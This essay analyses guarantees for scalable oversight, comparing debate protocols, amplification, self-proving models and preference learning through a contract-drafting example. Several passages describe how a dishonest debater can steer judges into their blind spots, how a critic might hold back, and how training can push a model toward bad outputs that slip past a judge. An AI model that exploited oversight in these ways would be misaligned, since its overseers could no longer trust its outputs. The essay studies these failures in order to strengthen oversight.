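| Iterated amplification | A tree of consulted people | Average over practice questions | Splits into questions a person can answer | Good judgment at every step | Close imitation in every round | No promise |

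Rejecting a good contract wastes some of the firm's time, but accepting a bad one can lose it the deal. Li and colleagues' protocol takes the safer course with fragile arguments, because the prover loses if the critic calculates that the argument is less stable than the agreed limit allows. Single-prover proofs, such as those of Guan and colleagues, include no such check, so a bad contract can pass if the firm wrongly assumes that its computation is robust.

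Debate cannot establish an answer to some questions. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of its research agenda, notes that the theorems for prover–estimator debate guarantee nothing for these questions, so the debate could output anything. It calls for theorems with a weaker aim, under which the model would at least give its honest best guess.

### Where a data distribution comes back

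None of the debate theorems uses preference data, but most judge-based schemes still depend on some distribution. It can come from the questions, a verifier's training examples or the base model.

Prover–estimator debate, self-proving models and amplification are guaranteed to succeed only on average over a distribution of questions. The guarantees for the other debate protocols and single-prover proofs hold for every input that meets their conditions, but they still assume that people answer single questions well. The evidence for this assumption comes from questions that people normally get. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* contrasts this natural distribution with the induced distribution, which is made up of the questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well.

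Suppose lawyers answer 99.9 percent of ordinary questions correctly. If a dishonest debater can steer every debate to the remaining 0.1 percent, the judge is always wrong. In general, the error rate in debates can be as high as the ordinary error rate multiplied by the largest ratio of a question's frequency in debates to its frequency in ordinary work. This ratio is a coverage coefficient for questions instead of responses. The firm can address this by running the trained debaters to see which questions come up and how often, then giving those questions to better lawyers with more time. It could sample new drafts from a model just as easily, but no lawyer could grade a whole draft.

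A learned verifier is only as good as its training examples. This limits prover–verifier games and any debate in which a model replaces the human judge. Self-proving models avoid the problem because people write the verifier and prove it sound. Debates in which people settle the last question also avoid it, but training may take millions of human verdicts.

Reinforcement learning also depends on base-model coverage. For a self-proving model or a single prover, poor coverage harms only completeness. In a debate it can harm soundness too, because the critic also has to learn and may never find the decisive objection to a false claim. Amplification depends less on coverage when it trains by imitation, because the model copies answers it might never have sampled itself.

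Only the soundness of a self-proving model avoids all of these distributions, and it requires a mathematical definition of correctness.

### Agreement with a judge is not truth

Suppose training works perfectly and the model's output always agrees with M^O. The output can still be false.

One reason is that small questions may need as much judgment as large ones. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to the safety of another. Experts disagree about such questions, and sometimes most of them are wrong. Most nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed that light travels through a medium called the aether. If they had judged a debate on whether the aether exists, they would probably have approved every step of the argument that it does. Experiments and a better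 theory later corrected the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety research can't count on such corrections, because a developer might deploy a dangerous model before anyone notices the mistake.

M can also combine correct answers badly. Suppose ten papers support the claim that a model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If they all rely on one theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance rises to around 5 percent. Bowkis and colleagues think that no existing protocol handles this problem satisfactorily.

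Questions of value are harder still, because no later experiment can show that the judge was wrong. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* predicts that people will disagree about what is good even after unlimited reflection. If so, the ideal judge's answer depends on whose judgment O represents. The right answer can also depend on the community. In a trust game, for example, one player gives money to another, who decides how much to return, and cultures may differ on what is fair. Debate might also make judgments worse, because a judge who readily accepts statements that fit a prejudice will reward debaters for making them. The essay suggests that debate may improve the judgment of people above some threshold of ability and worsen it for those below, but does not settle whether people are above the threshold.

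Defenders of these schemes can reply that errors are easier to find in small questions. The same essay describes an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which a lay judge sided with the lying debater after misunderstanding the question. In the next debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout, which solved the problem. Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing non-expert judges on tasks where experts can supply the right answers.

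Protocols can also add redundancy. *Dodging systematic human errors* assumes people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, without assuming which ones. Bob, the critic, may overrule the judge's answers on any set of questions up to that share. With unlimited debaters, Alice then wins only if she has an argument that holds under every such set of errors.

Readers of the post objected that nobody can measure ε directly for questions without known answers. The reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes estimate it, and that developers could otherwise raise ε until debate stops being useful, then lower it a little. But the second method sets ε by how much error debate can tolerate, and people may be wrong more often than that.

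The other difficulty is that the questions relevant to any one claim are a tiny share of all questions. Suppose the natural distribution is spread evenly over ten billion legal questions and ε is 0.1 percent. Bob may then overrule ten million answers, more than enough to cover all 2,001,000 questions about the contract, so no contract could pass. Measuring ε against the induced distribution would shrink Bob's allowance, but that distribution changes with the debaters.

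The reply is therefore convincing for factual questions where someone can find out the answer. It is weak for mistakes that everyone shares, and weakest for values. For disputes about values, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* recommends that the system fall back on waiting for people to deliberate further or choosing an action that is reasonable whichever side is right. Preference learning has the same weakness, since its true reward is whatever score explains people's choices.

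### Using verdicts as labels

A coverage guarantee fails where there are no labelled examples, and an assisted judge can label examples that no unaided person could. This makes it possible to combine the two approaches. Ye and colleagues analyze a training loop that suits the purpose, because it accepts any fixed source of preferences, including circular ones. For the drafting model, it might go as follows:

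1. The firm samples a batch of client instructions. For each one, the current model writes a draft, and a second model, chosen to explore where the preference model is least certain, writes another.
2. Each draft goes through a debate, and a lawyer settles the disputed point. A draft that passes beats one that fails, and a coin toss breaks ties.
3. The firm fits a preference model to all the verdicts so far, retrains the drafting model against it and starts again.

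The coverage coefficient no longer appears in the theorem. Its place is taken by the eluder coefficient d, which limits how often new drafts can surprise a preference model that fits all the earlier verdicts. The loop needs T = 2d rounds, if d stays constant, with

m = 18·T·log(2T·|P|/δ)/ε²

comparisons in each round, where |P| is the number of candidate preference functions. With d = 10, ε = 0.1 and a log term of 10, this comes to 20 rounds of 360,000 comparisons. Leaving aside the KL penalty, at least one of the 20 models then passes debates at a rate within 20 percentage points of any rival model's.

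These 7.2 million comparisons require 14.4 million debates. Even if a lawyer spent only one minute on each debate, the work would take 240,000 hours, or more than 120 working years. The firm would have to train a model to give most of the verdicts, and that model would again depend on its training examples. In their own experiment, Ye and colleagues got all the preferences from a language model and ran three rounds.

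Even with the loop, the guarantee also depends on the base model. The theorem covers only rivals whose drafts the base model could have written. It also assumes that the firm can compute the best policy for any given preference model, which may take an enormous search if the base model rarely writes good drafts.

The loop's results are relative to the judge, and the pattern of the judge's errors can matter more than their number. Suppose one in a million of the starting model's drafts is excellent, and two judges always pass those but also pass 1 percent of bad drafts. The first judge is careless and has a 1 percent chance of passing any bad draft, independently in each debate. The second has a blind spot and always passes one kind of bad draft, which makes up 1 percent of bad drafts, but never passes the others.

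If the firm rewards the model's pass rate under a KL penalty of strength 0.05, a model trained with the careless judge writes excellent drafts 99.7 percent of the time. A model trained with the judge that has the blind spot writes an excellent draft about once in 10,000 attempts, and almost all its other drafts are the bad kind that always passes.

Worst-case soundness is thus especially valuable in a training loop, because it limits every bad draft's chance of passing. A low average error rate can still let some kinds of bad draft pass often, and training will push the model toward them. Worst-case soundness can't correct systematic errors in O itself, however, such as a type of clause that lawyers always misread.

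Kenton and colleagues tested a simpler combination, using debate verdicts as the reward for solving mathematics problems, and this kept the solver's accuracy from declining. They also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its visible replies to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, letting the solver answer the critic improved both the verdicts and the solutions, though they call this result tentative. Extra rounds of debate may therefore help most when the judge is far weaker than the model, as it would be for work beyond human ability.

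### Which guarantee suits which task

For work that people can check in steps, a guarantee relative to a judge is easier to obtain than one limited by preference data. A model that writes formal proofs needs only a sound program to check them. A contract requires more, because the drafting model has to write out the whole record, the critic has to find the bad entry, and the lawyers have to answer consistently. These requirements are demanding, but none of them calls for an earlier draft as good as the new one.

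When a conclusion rests on a lot of independent evidence, as in the drug review, both kinds of guarantee are feasible. A judge needs to ask only a few questions, because a false conclusion requires many false answers. Preference data also works fairly well if each piece of evidence contributes separately to the result, since comparisons of old combinations are then informative about new ones. Showing that the evidence is independent is difficult. UK AISI lists this as an open problem and points out that human biases are highly correlated between judges and over time, so consulting more people may repeat the same mistake.

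Both kinds of guarantee are hard to obtain when a conclusion depends on one delicate chain of reasoning. Li and colleagues' lower bound shows that a critic and judge can't check such a conclusion efficiently if they treat human judgment as a black box. Preference learning can need exponentially many examples if people label only finished attempts. Doubly-efficient debate still works if the debaters can write out the chain and the critic already knows how people would judge each step.

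Such chains are probably common, since UK AISI expects most arguments in practice to contain at least one unstable step. For example, a model might restate a vague question more precisely before it gathers evidence, and a bad restatement would ruin everything that follows. The theorems for prover–estimator debate assume that everyone already knows the right answer at such steps, which UK AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. UK AISI hopes a future theorem could require less stability by ruling out only deliberate mistakes.

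Preference data has the advantage when people know something they can't put into an argument. A lawyer can prefer one clause to another without knowing how to explain why, and a reward model can learn from that choice. But once the model is better than lawyers at spotting risky clauses, they can't confirm its judgments by comparing drafts or following an argument. Developers could train the model on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, but Bowkis and colleagues note that nobody can measure whether it did without some way to judge the harder task.

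### The case for coverage and the case against it

The best reason to prefer coverage is that developers can often tell when it is missing. They know how likely the old and new models are to write each response, and can estimate the density coefficient from those probabilities. If the estimate is a trillion, they can see that the bound is useless. They have no comparable way to measure whether debate training has reached an equilibrium, whether a critic is holding back, or how often people err on questions that nobody has answered before.

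Evidence about human judges adds to this worry. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed earlier experiments and found that human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

Some theorems also require less coverage than pessimistic learning over a whole dataset might suggest. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove that RLHF needs coverage only of policies within a certain KL distance of the reference policy, while DPO needs coverage of all policies. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a bound that requires coverage only of the base model and doesn't use pessimism.

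These weaker requirements still leave the bounds loose when training changes the model a lot. Song and colleagues note that the density ratio can grow exponentially even when the KL distance is small. At a distance of 1, a response that the new policy gives 1 percent of the time could have become about e¹⁰⁰ times as likely. In the greedy-sampling bound, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to η·exp(2η + 1), where 1/η is the strength of the KL penalty. With a penalty of strength 1, a coverage coefficient of 1, a log term of 10 and an error of 0.03, about 40,000 comparisons are enough. But if rewards run from 0 to 1, the best policy under that penalty can make a response at most 2.7 times as likely as before. At a strength of 0.05, the bound rises above 10²² comparisons.

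A developer also can't see every way that coverage might fail. The assumption that the reward class contains the true reward is as hard to check as any assumption in debate. It matters most for exceptional drafts, where shared features are least reliable, and more comparisons of ordinary drafts won't change that.

Researchers can work toward meeting the conditions for a judge-based guarantee by training better critics, finding more stable arguments and giving judges more time. These guarantees can fail without warning, so a firm should not rely on one until it has tested its judges and critics on problems with known answers. But when a draft is unlike anything in the preference data, a judge who can check its steps is the only realistic source of a guarantee.
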